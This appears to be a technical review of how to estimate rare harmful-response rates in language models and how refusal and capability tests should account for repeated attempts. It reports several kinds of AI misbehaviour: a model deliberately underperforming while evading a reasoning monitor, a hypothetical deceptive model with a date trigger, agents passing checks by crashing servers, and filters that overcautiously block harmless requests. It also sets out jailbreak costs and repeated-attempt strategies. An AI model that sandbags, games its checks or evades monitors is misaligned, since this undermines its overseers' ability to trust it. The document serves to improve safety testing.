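| Response | Probability, tested model | Probability, modified copy | Weight | Expected number in 100 draws | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | 0.008% | 10% | 0.0008 | 10 | 0.008 |
| Harmful B | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 10 | 0.002 |
| Harmless | 99.99% | 80% | not counted | 80 | 0 |

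The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 100 gives the correct answer, one in 10,000. With 100 responses from the tested model itself, the tester would have only a 1% chance of seeing any harm.

In Angell and colleagues' experiments, estimates from 1,000 responses per request generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000. For probabilities around one in 10,000, 500 responses were enough. They estimate that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer responses than direct sampling. They also tested it on flattery and invented facts in response to harmless questions, and it was always at least as accurate as direct sampling with the same number of responses.

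However, the comparison for harmful requests leaves out every request that produced no harmful response in 10,000 tries, so it doesn't check the smallest estimates, such as the 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. The direct counts are also rough, since ten harmful responses in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

Importance sampling fails when the copy misbehaves in different ways from the tested model. Suppose the tested model gives unwanted response A 0.002% of the time and unwanted response B 0.008%, for a combined rate of 0.01%, while the copy gives A 20% of the time and B only 0.01%. If each test uses 100 draws, B never appears in about 99% of tests, and the estimate is around 0.002%, five times too low. In the remaining 1%, a single B has a weight of 0.8 and raises the estimate to about 0.8%, which is 80 times too high. The method is still right on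 average, but almost every estimate is wrong. Repeating the test a few times would probably give similarly low estimates, so the tester would have no warning.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that long responses have less stable weights. The weight of a response is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If each ratio is off by 1% in the same direction, the weight of a 500-token response changes by a factor of about 145.

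Yang and colleagues made the copy in a different way and estimated the probabilities of more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. They chose events whose probabilities they could check independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens. For the rarest token events, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the work of making the copy. On GPT-2, each estimate for an event rarer than one in 10 million used 128 responses, and 95% of these estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. These results show that very small probabilities can be measured in principle, but the models had at most 2.6 billion weights and most of the events were much easier to define than harm.

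Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the tested model, so they don't need a modified copy. They periodically move more of the sampling budget to partial responses that look likely to end in the rare event. This should help most when harmful responses show early signs of harm, because the method has little basis for choosing among partial responses if they look harmless until the last sentence. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a related technique to the model's internal signals.

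### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Logit path extrapolation, a method from May 2026, also uses a less safe version of the model. It blends the token scores of the two versions in different proportions and measures how often each blend fails, rather than reweighting responses. When failures are not too common, the logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend moves toward the tested model. Extending the line to the tested model gives an estimate of its failure rate. For example, if three evenly spaced blends fail 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, and the tested model is four steps further along, the estimate is one in 10 million.

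The method's developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model. From harmful requests that the model had refused in all of 100 responses, they tried to identify those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 responses. The method did this as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses, and better than importance sampling. This tests how well the method separates riskier requests from safer ones. Estimates that were ten times too high for every request could still score perfectly, so the thirtyfold saving doesn't show that the estimated probabilities were accurate.

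A commenter objected that the method can miss some forms of the behavior. Suppose a model recommends the wrong dose of a drug once in 100,000 attempts and the wrong drug once in a million, and the less safe version recommends only the wrong drug more often. As the blend moves toward the less safe version, only wrong drugs become common, so the line reflects only that mistake. It gives an estimate of about one in a million, which is 11 times lower than the combined rate of both mistakes.

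Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to avoid security flaws in short pieces of code, then estimated how often the flaws still occurred. Their method, ALE, extrapolates along a line and needs judged responses from only one blended model. It calculates the line's slope from how the probability of each failed response would change with the blend. They also applied importance sampling to the same responses. The extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count for 37 of 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. Each batch contained about 1,000 judged responses, whereas direct counts at the lowest rates can take hundreds of thousands.

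The two methods were inaccurate in different cases. On one programming task, the blended model produced none of the flawed programs that the tested model wrote. Importance sampling gave an estimate about 77 times too low, while extrapolation's was only 31% too high. On another task, the blended model reproduced about an eighth of the tested model's failures, and even extrapolation gave an estimate eight times too low. When the blended model reproduced nearly all the failures, importance sampling was usually closer, and extrapolation's estimate was once five times too high.

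An auditor wouldn't know which situation applied, because Reichherzer and colleagues could measure the overlap only after counting failures directly, which takes many samples. A large disagreement between the two estimates is a useful warning, but agreement doesn't prove either one right, since both could miss the same kind of failure.

### How much harmless rewording changes the probability

Apart from Wu and Hilton's, these methods mostly estimate the probability of failure for a single request in a fixed wording. To see how much the wording matters, Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. The paraphrases generally kept the original meaning and were not designed to get around refusals. Using importance sampling, they found that rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders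 of magnitude.

For the request to Phi-4 with an estimated 5 in a trillion chance of a harmful response, the riskiest paraphrase had an estimated chance of 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher. For another Phi-4 request, paraphrasing raised the estimate from about one in a million to 19%. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such increases, and nobody could check the estimate of 5 in a trillion. But direct sampling confirmed that the riskiest paraphrases were much more dangerous than the original requests. The table shows how many of 100 requests produced at least one harmful response in 100 attempts.

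| Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

For Phi-4, 100 attempts with the riskiest paraphrase succeeded on about as large a share of requests as 10,000 attempts with the original wording, which succeeded on 27% of the full set. Someone who didn't know which paraphrase was riskiest could make 100 attempts with each of the 25, for a total of only 2,500. A very low estimate for a single wording is therefore poor evidence that training has removed the behavior.

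Angell and colleagues used estimates for some of the paraphrases to predict the highest probability among the rest. They calculated the chance that at least one of $n$ new wordings exceeds some level with the formula for independent attempts, replacing $p$ with the share of tested wordings above that level. The predictions were accurate, but the random split put paraphrases of the same requests in both groups, so the test only shows that the method works for new wordings of familiar requests. Predicting results for new requests is harder. The formula also can't predict probabilities higher than any among the tested wordings, because the share above that level is zero.

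### Forecasting the worst request among many

Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of the unwanted behavior for each request in a small test set, then try to forecast probabilities higher than any in that set. They forecast the level that only one request in $n$ would exceed, as a guide to the highest probability among $n$ requests.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type and convert each request's probability $p$ into a score:

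$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

A higher probability gives a higher score. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of requests with scores above $\psi$, the Gumbel assumption implies that for high scores

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

where $a$ is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one request in $n$ exceeds has $S = 1/n$, so solving for it gives

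$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

(This is the version in Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*. The original paper has the wrong sign for $b$.) Converting the score back to a probability gives

$$-\log p = e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

This is another power law. Suppose one test request in 100 has a probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in requests then multiplies $-\log p$ by two thirds, and the forecast continues as follows.

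| Number of requests | Forecast probability for the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Even if the line is exactly right, the worst of $n$ requests has about a 63% chance of exceeding the forecast, so these figures are not upper limits.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across all settings, 72% were, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. To produce that average, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The forecasts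 were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because repeated sampling would have taken too much compute. A model can convey the same information in many other ways, so the true risk was higher than measured. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues estimated the probabilities from at least 100 responses per request, counting any response that contained a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Developers with access to the model's weights could use importance sampling to run this more realistic test with less compute.

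The forecast also assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests. Jones and colleagues did not test it on requests that differ, as future requests probably would if attackers adapted to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast can be wrong even if the kinds of requests stay the same. It is usually too high, which is the safer kind of error, but it can be too low if the test misses a rare group of especially risky requests. If one request in 10,000 belongs to such a group, a test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of missing the group entirely, while a service that receives 100,000 requests would see about ten from it.

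Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training models so that their failures become easier to forecast. This reduced forecasting errors in two small experiments, one with a language model guarding a password and one with a program moving through a grid. But the training needs examples of the risky group, and developers may not know that the group exists. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton gives the extreme example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If none of the test requests suggest that date, even a perfect fit to their scores would not help predict what the model will do then.

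## How tests of refusal should allow for repeated attempts

A test of refusals should allow about as many attempts as a real attacker could make. That number depends on what an attempt costs, how quickly the provider accepts requests, how soon it intervenes, and whether the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked.

### What repetition costs

Suppose a model gives a harmful response to some request once in 10,000 attempts. An attacker then needs 10,000 attempts on average. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, gives a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, 10,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each cost $400, if nobody intervenes. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the attacker needs about 30,000 attempts, or $1,200. (The failure rate is made up for the example and says nothing about Fable 5.2 itself.)

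The actual cost could be much lower, because nearly all of the responses would be refusals, which are usually short. At 100 tokens each, 10,000 refusals cost about $40.

Even an amateur could afford these sums. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep misuse risk low. Its assumed attacker is a novice working alone with less than $30,000. At 4 cents per attempt, $30,000 buys 750,000 attempts, which gives a 53% chance of at least one success even if the model fails only once in a million attempts.

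Time and access are often tighter limits than money. Suppose an attacker has $1,000, a month, and 20 accounts. The money pays for 25,000 attempts. If the provider accepts 1,000 requests a day from each account, the attacker has time for 600,000. But if the provider closes each account after ten suspicious requests, the attacker gets only 200. The tester should plan for the smallest of these numbers, here 200, which gives the attacker a 2% chance of succeeding at least once if the model's failure rate is one in 10,000.

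The attacker also has to find the one success among thousands of failures. A program can discard plain refusals, but someone has to judge what is left. Anyone can recognize an insulting message, but a novice can't tell a correct laboratory procedure from a plausible wrong one. If one correct procedure is mixed in with 20 plausible wrong ones, and each takes a week to check, finding the correct one will take about 11 weeks on average, however cheap the tokens are. In a prompt injection attack, by contrast, the attacker often knows at once that it worked, because the stolen files arrive.

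### Bans, and models without them

The next table shows how a ban changes the attacker's cost. It assumes that the provider flags every attempt and bans an account after ten, and that each new account costs the attacker $20 in money and effort.

| Chance of success per attempt | Average cost without bans | Accounts needed on average | Average cost with bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $0.40 | 1.5 | $31 |
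| 1 in 100 | $4 | 10 | $213 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $40 | 100 | $2,050 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $400 | 1,000 | $20,400 |

If an identity check limits each person to one account, the attacker in the last row has only a 0.1% chance of succeeding, while the one in the first row has a 65% chance. Bans therefore help most when safety training has already made the behavior rare. They are less effective when the provider misses attempts. If it flags only one attempt in ten, each account lasts for about 100 attempts, and the attacker in the last row needs about 100 accounts instead of 1,000.

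Spreading the attempts over several weeks may not hide them, because Anthropic by default requires 30-day data retention for its Fable models so that it can monitor their use. But if Anthropic finds the attacker a week after an attempt succeeds, the attacker already has the response.

Testers who keep losing their accounts to bans spend less time looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the testers' accounts open but telling them whenever they would have been banned. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, and the developer adds that time to the testers' results for each ban they would have received.

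None of these limits apply to open-weight models. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without an account, filters or monitoring by a provider. Only their computing budget limits the number of attempts, so a test that ends after 100 or 10,000 may stop before an attacker would. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model, which may be easier than asking it 10,000 times. A refusal test of an open-weight model should therefore include retraining as well as repeated requests.

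### How many attempts researchers recommend

Some researchers recommend only a few attempts per request. Larsen suggests at least three, and ten or more before a decision to release a model. Larsen bases this on how often a small sample gives the same majority label (refusal, partial compliance or compliance) as all 20 responses to a request. For Llama 3.1 8B, one response matched the full set 92.5% of the time, three matched 95.1% and ten 97.8%. Fewer attempts are enough at low temperatures. Under greedy decoding, a single response matched the majority label of five responses 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1.

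This is a sensible way to measure what a model usually does, but an attacker needs only one success. If a model complies with a request once in 20 attempts, its majority label is "refusal", yet someone with 100 attempts has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one compliant response. Larsen's Safety Stability Index has the same limitation. It is the share of responses to a request that have the most common label, so a model that refuses 19 times out of 20 and one that complies 19 times out of 20 both score 0.95. A model that always complies gets a perfect score of 1. Larsen recommends publishing the index alongside refusal rates, which are needed to interpret it.

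Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, also settle on about three responses per request. They found that most of the increase in observed failures came within the first few responses. However, they drew at most five, used small models, and labeled the responses with simple rules. The next table shows why a rare failure would not appear in such a test.

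| Attempts per request | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100 failure | 1-in-1,000 failure | 1-in-10,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 63% |

Feng and colleagues argue for estimating the whole curve of ASR@N, the attack success rate within N attempts, so that readers can look up the result for whatever number of attempts they consider realistic. Their method, SABER, forecasts success rates at many attempts from a smaller number. For one combination of attack, model and judge, it used ten attempts per request to forecast a success rate of 93.05% at 50 attempts, close to the true rate of 93.3%. Using only 80 of the 159 requests raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.1 percentage points.

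The same method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a target success rate $\tau$:

$$N_\tau = n\left(\frac{1-\text{ASR@}n}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts in the test and $\alpha$ is the exponent from the fitted Beta distribution. In the earlier example, where $\alpha$ was 0.4, the success rate was 74% after 100 attempts, and reaching 95% would take about 6,200 attempts per request. Feng and colleagues checked the formula on three real cases using 200 attempts per request. The formula predicted that a 95% success rate would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These are short extrapolations, and the formula would fail if some requests could never succeed.

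A curve shows how many requests fail, but not which ones or how close the others are to failing. Angell and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the probability of a harmful response to each request. With those probabilities, a tester can calculate the result for any number of attempts and see whether the risk comes from a few requests or from many. Their method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. Developers have that access, so they have less excuse than outsiders for publishing only a single average.

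CAISI recommends multiple attempts wherever an attacker can easily repeat an attack, but it doesn't specify how many. This is the best starting point because it bases the test on what an attacker could do. A developer could draw 100 responses per request and publish how the chance of at least one non-refusal rises with the number of attempts, up to the number its rate limits and bans allow. For the most dangerous subjects, it could use separate estimates for each request.

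### The case against very large numbers

With enough attempts, a test may mostly measure the judge's mistakes, such as incoherent responses that it wrongly accepts. People can remove these errors by reading the flagged responses, so large tests need careful checking but are still worth running.

A success rate also counts a trivial failure the same as a dangerous one. Larsen found that refusals were least stable for requests for copyrighted text, and a model that sometimes quotes a song lyric should not be rated as unsafe as one that sometimes explains how to make a weapon. Nguyen and colleagues recommend defining success separately for each kind of harm. A harassing message can do harm by itself, but instructions may need to be correct and usable before they help anyone.

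The most serious objection is that developers might block harmless requests to improve their scores. If a model answers a borderline request once in 1,000 attempts, that request will almost certainly count as a failure in a test with 10,000. The easiest fix is to make the model or its filters refuse anything similar. Anthropic's cybersecurity filters for Fable 5 already block many harmless requests on purpose so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The company calls this a safety margin and made it larger than for earlier models. It later changed the same model's biology filters to reduce false alarms substantially.

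False alarms can also get harmless users banned. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, a biology student who sends 1,000 of them will get about ten flags, enough for a ban under the rule in the earlier example. Testers who allow many attempts should therefore report how often the same system refuses harmless requests. It makes sense to reserve the most attempts for harms so severe that a single success matters.

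### Grading by effort and severity

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how long experts take to defeat them. Its testers look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets around a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, that differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed for certain kinds of request. According to a summary of a talk by AISI's Xander Davies, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), defeating the safeguards took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Even so, AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

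An attacker who repeats a request pays for more attempts with every answer, while one who pays for the expert hours to find a universal jailbreak can then use it on many requests. At $400 per success, getting 50 answers through repetition would cost $20,000. With a universal jailbreak that cost $300 to find, the same answers would cost little more than $300 in total. A very low probability of success per attempt on plainly worded requests therefore offers little protection if universal jailbreaks are cheap to find.

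In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated that cost for four commercial models. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from known techniques and called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five dangerous subject areas.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Average cost to find one |
|---|---|---|
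| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last two figures, which come from FAR.AI's summary *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), are statistical lower limits, because the search found nothing. Skill changed the results a great deal. Of 500 attacks that experts assembled, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, but again none were universal against the other two models. The test left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, so a determined attacker might pay less than these prices suggest. Timm and colleagues also point out that an attacker who fails with one model can switch to another. Making a strong model's failures another hundred times rarer does little for public safety if attackers can get the same help from a comparable model for $58.

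Anthropic has proposed a draft scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It adds up scores for four things: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers can find it. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the rating is 0 regardless of the other scores. For example, getting a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw would rate 0 today because every scanner detects it, though it would have been serious in December 2021, when the flaw was new.

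The scale has no score for the number of attempts. A jailbreak that works once in 10,000 tries could still rate highly if a program makes the attempts and detects the one that succeeds. But if only an expert can pick out the outputs that work, the first score goes down, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

Clymer and colleagues propose a way to combine effort and severity. Each tester works through a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots the number fulfilled against the hours spent. Each response is scored from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards), so a vague answer adds little to the count. The developer then compares the hours needed with estimates of how long real attackers would persist to calculate the expected harm the model adds. The result is in units that decision-makers can use, such as deaths per year, but it depends heavily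 on expert guesses about the attackers. The paper describes a hypothetical developer and doesn't apply the method to a real model.

### When layers multiply

Commercial models usually run behind filters, so a harmful response reaches the attacker only if the model complies and the filter misses it:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{model complies}) \times P(\text{filter misses} \mid \text{model complies})$$

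The vertical bar means "given that". In the cost example, a filter that misses 1% of harmful responses cuts the attacker's success rate to one in a million and raises their average cost from $400 to $40,000.

The formula is always correct, but testers often put the wrong number into it. A filter's average miss rate on a standard test set gives the right answer only if the filter's failures are independent of the model's. They may not be, because an unusual wording that confuses the model can also confuse the filter. Two filters' failures can also overlap. If each filter independently misses 10% of harmful responses, together they miss 1%. But in the study of the judge Jev, two other classifiers each missed about half of the harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. With that much overlap, two filters that each miss 10% would together miss 5%.

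It also matters whether a filter's misses are random. Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful responses because it always recognizes 99 wordings in 100 and never recognizes the other one. Someone who repeats a recognized wording will never succeed, while someone who happens to repeat an unrecognized one needs only 10,000 attempts on average, the same as with no filter. An average over all wordings would not show this difference.

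Timm and colleagues recommend filtering requests and responses separately and monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, so that one layer can catch what another misses. To check whether this works, testers should run the response filter on harmful responses that the model gave during the attack. If it blocks 300 out of 300 independent responses, it probably misses fewer than 1% of such responses. Testing the complete product directly would take about three million attempts to rule out a success rate above one in a million.

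### What a complete report states

A reader should be able to take the published results and redo the calculation for a different attacker. The checklist from Nguyen and colleagues covers much of what this requires. A complete report gives:

- the requests, how the testers chose them, and any changes to the wording
- the exact model version and its sampling settings, including temperature, truncation and whether the model reasoned before answering
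- the number of attempts per request, the rule for stopping, the cost, and the success rate at several numbers of attempts
- the success rate for the original requests with the same number of attempts, so that readers can separate the effect of an attack from the effect of repetition
- what counted as a success, how severe the successes were, and how often the judge was wrong when people checked its decisions, especially on the responses it had flagged
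- the number of successes for each request, with an upper limit on the failure rate where there were none
- how much the results changed when the testers repeated the whole test
- the filters, rate limits and bans in force, the results with and without them, and which model answered if the product sends some requests to another one
- how often the same system refused harmless requests

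## How tests of dangerous capabilities should allow for repeated attempts

A capability test measures whether a model could help with something dangerous if it tried, whereas a refusal test measures whether it will. Developers use capability tests to decide how strong their safeguards need to be. Refusals interfere with these tests because they can make a capable model look incapable.

### Taking refusals out of the test

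OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much refusals can lower a model's score on a capability test. The model scored 63.3% on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical problems in biology labs, well below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. But it had refused or only partly answered many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested the model, leaves refused questions out of its scores. If OpenAI's figures come from a single pass through the questions, that method would give 38 correct answers out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the warning level.

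A more direct method is to test a helpful-only version, which lacks the training to refuse. Anthropic did this to find out whether Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign. The released model refuses such tasks, but the helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run a campaign by itself. For open-weight models, outsiders can make helpful-only versions. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025) does so by fine-tuning the model or suppressing the internal signals that lead to refusals.

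Switching off a product's filters isn't always enough to measure what a model can do, because the model may still refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers versions with no biological safeguards, with only the filters off, and with all safeguards on. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an update that refused every request. With the filters off, this test would therefore have measured mostly capability in the early version and only refusal in the update.

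A model could also fail on purpose. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. Allowing more attempts doesn't solve this problem if the model underperforms on purpose in all of them.

### Any success or the average

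The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. It is the counterpart of ASR@N, and testers can calculate it with the estimator from the section on statistical methods. When $k$ is 1, it equals the average success rate.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open DeepSeek model a set of real software bugs to fix. The model fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250 attempts per bug. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. With five attempts per bug, the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for about $11 in total, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the same software framework, fixed 26.7% with one attempt per bug for $51. A test that allows every model one attempt can therefore underrate a cheap model that an attacker can afford to run many times.

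Pass@k can also overstate what a model knows. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of a set of mathematics problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues checked only the final answer, so many of these successes were probably lucky guesses. In programming contests, where a whole program has to pass a series of tests, none of the eight Pythia models solved any problem in 10,000 attempts. Lucky guesses also inflate pass@k on multiple-choice questions, as the four-option example in the first section showed.

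### Can the attacker recognize a success?

Repeated attempts help only if someone can pick out the one that worked. On the same mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B found the right answer at least once for 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts and for 98.4% in 10,000. Brown and colleagues then chose one answer per problem without knowing which was right, either by majority vote or with another model that scored the answers. The best result rose only from 40.5% with 100 attempts to 41.4% with 10,000.

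A hacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked, because an exploit either gives control of the target program or doesn't. An attacker with a copy of the program can also try every candidate exploit in private. Pass@k is therefore the right measure for hacking, with $k$ set to the number of attempts a real attacker could make. That number is smaller when the target is a company's live network, because failed attempts may set off an alarm.

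The automatic checks in hacking tests are less reliable than this suggests. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI searched the logs of past tests for solutions that got around the task. In CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, at least 4.8% of the logs contained a false success, in which the model had crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. If every attempt had a 4.8% chance of passing the check this way, a model with no real ability would pass 39% of the tasks within ten attempts. A real attacker who wanted the server's data would notice the difference at once, so these false successes are errors in the test's check, and reading the logs carefully can correct them.

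A novice in biology gains much less from extra attempts because separating a correct procedure from plausible wrong ones can take weeks. OpenAI also expects that a novice would need tailored help with many steps. If a project needs ten correct answers in a row and the model gets each right 90% of the time, the whole sequence is right 35% of the time. At 20% per answer, the whole sequence is right about once in ten million attempts. For this kind of attacker, average accuracy is a much better measure of the danger than pass@k.

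An expert can check more of the answers, so pass@k becomes relevant again when the concern is misuse by a trained biologist. Some novices could also ask the same question repeatedly and look for agreement among the answers. That works if the wrong answers differ from one another, but a model with a common misconception will repeat the same mistake more often than it gives the right answer.

### Compliance and correctness together

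Suppose a released model complies with a dangerous request in 1% of attempts, and 20% of its compliant answers are correct. FAR.AI's toolkit multiplies the same two quantities, compliance and accuracy, to measure what it calls effective dangerous capability. Here the product is 0.2% per attempt, so the chance of at least one correct answer in 1,000 attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 0.20)^{1000} \approx 86\%$$

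On average, those 1,000 attempts produce ten compliant answers, of which two are correct, and the attacker may not know which two. The last column of the table gives the chance that an attacker who picks one of the compliant answers at random ends up with a correct one.

| Attempts | At least one compliant answer | At least one correct answer | Correct answer after a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
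| 10 | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 18% | 13% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 86% | 20% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 20% |

An attacker who can check the answers keeps gaining from more attempts. One who can't is stuck at 20%, the model's average accuracy.

The example also suggests how to choose $k$ for a helpful-only version. At 1% compliance, 1,000 requests to the released model yield about ten real tries at the task, so the closest match is pass@10. That would be 89%, slightly higher than the released model's 86% because the number of compliant answers varies. If bans limit the attacker to 200 requests, $k$ should be about two.

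All of this assumes that each compliant answer has an independent 20% chance of being correct. If the model instead always got the same 20% of questions right and the rest wrong, more attempts would never raise its share of correct answers above 20%.

### Are answers obtained against training worse?

The calculation also assumes that a model is as accurate when an attacker gets around its training as it is normally. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, tested this with questions that have known answers. They made models refuse harmless subjects, such as school mathematics, then used eight kinds of attack to get answers anyway. They measured the loss of accuracy as

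$$\frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

and counted only responses that weren't refusals. The loss reached 92% for attacks that heavily rewrote the request but was close to zero for some others. It was no smaller in larger Llama models.

The attacks that barely reduced accuracy are the most informative about safety training. If teaching a model to refuse mathematics had damaged its mathematical ability, no attack could have recovered its normal accuracy. In these experiments, refusal training seems to have left that ability almost entirely intact.

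More capable models lose less accuracy when they are jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 attacks to Claude models on five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. The strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. Many of the attacks disguised the text of the question, and the weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode it.

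In the combined example, a 7.7% loss would lower the accuracy of compliant answers from 20% to 18.5%, and would lower the chance of at least one correct answer in 1,000 attempts from 86% to 84%. A 33.1% loss would lower that chance to 74%, and a 92% loss would lower it to 15%. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers of leading models not count on such losses when arguing that a model is safe.

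Losses may be greater on long tasks. Across all the models, accuracy fell by an average of 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning, compared with 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test of a helpful-only Opus 4.6 working as an agent, the average loss was 40%. Small losses at each step could add up to a loss that large. If a task has ten steps and the model normally gets each right 95% of the time, it completes the task 60% of the time. With 7.7% less accuracy at each step, it would complete the task only 27% of the time.

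Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models and used harmless questions. For each attack, they tried ten ways of asking for an answer and reported the best. An attacker who can't check answers would find it hard to do the same. Neither study measured how accurate answers are when they come from repeating a plain request. Repetition avoids one cause of lost accuracy because it adds no confusing text, but a model trained to give partial, safer answers, as GPT-5 was, might still leave out the details that matter.

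### How many attempts current tests use

Recent capability tests of leading models mostly use a few attempts and count them in different ways. The table gives examples from the GPT-6 Astra system card. Irregular is an outside security company.

| Test | Tester | How attempts count | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering (SRE-Bench) | OpenAI | At least one success in four | 68.7% | 99.2% |
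| Browser-engine flaws (ExploitBench) | OpenAI | Best progress over five | not stated | 100% |
| Long attacks (CyScenarioBench) | Irregular | Average success | 27% | 59% |
| Long attacks (CyScenarioBench) | Irregular | At least one success | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The ExploitBench score gives full credit if any of the five attempts takes control of the program. Otherwise, it counts each stage reached in at least one attempt, even if no single attempt reached them all. An attacker might not be able to combine five partial successes this way. For CyScenarioBench, the system card doesn't report how many attempts Irregular made at each challenge. Solving nine of ten challenges at least once would be far more impressive with three attempts at each than with 100.

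A few failures are weak evidence that a model can't do something. By the usual 95% bound, a model that fails all five attempts at a challenge could still have a 45% chance of success on each attempt.

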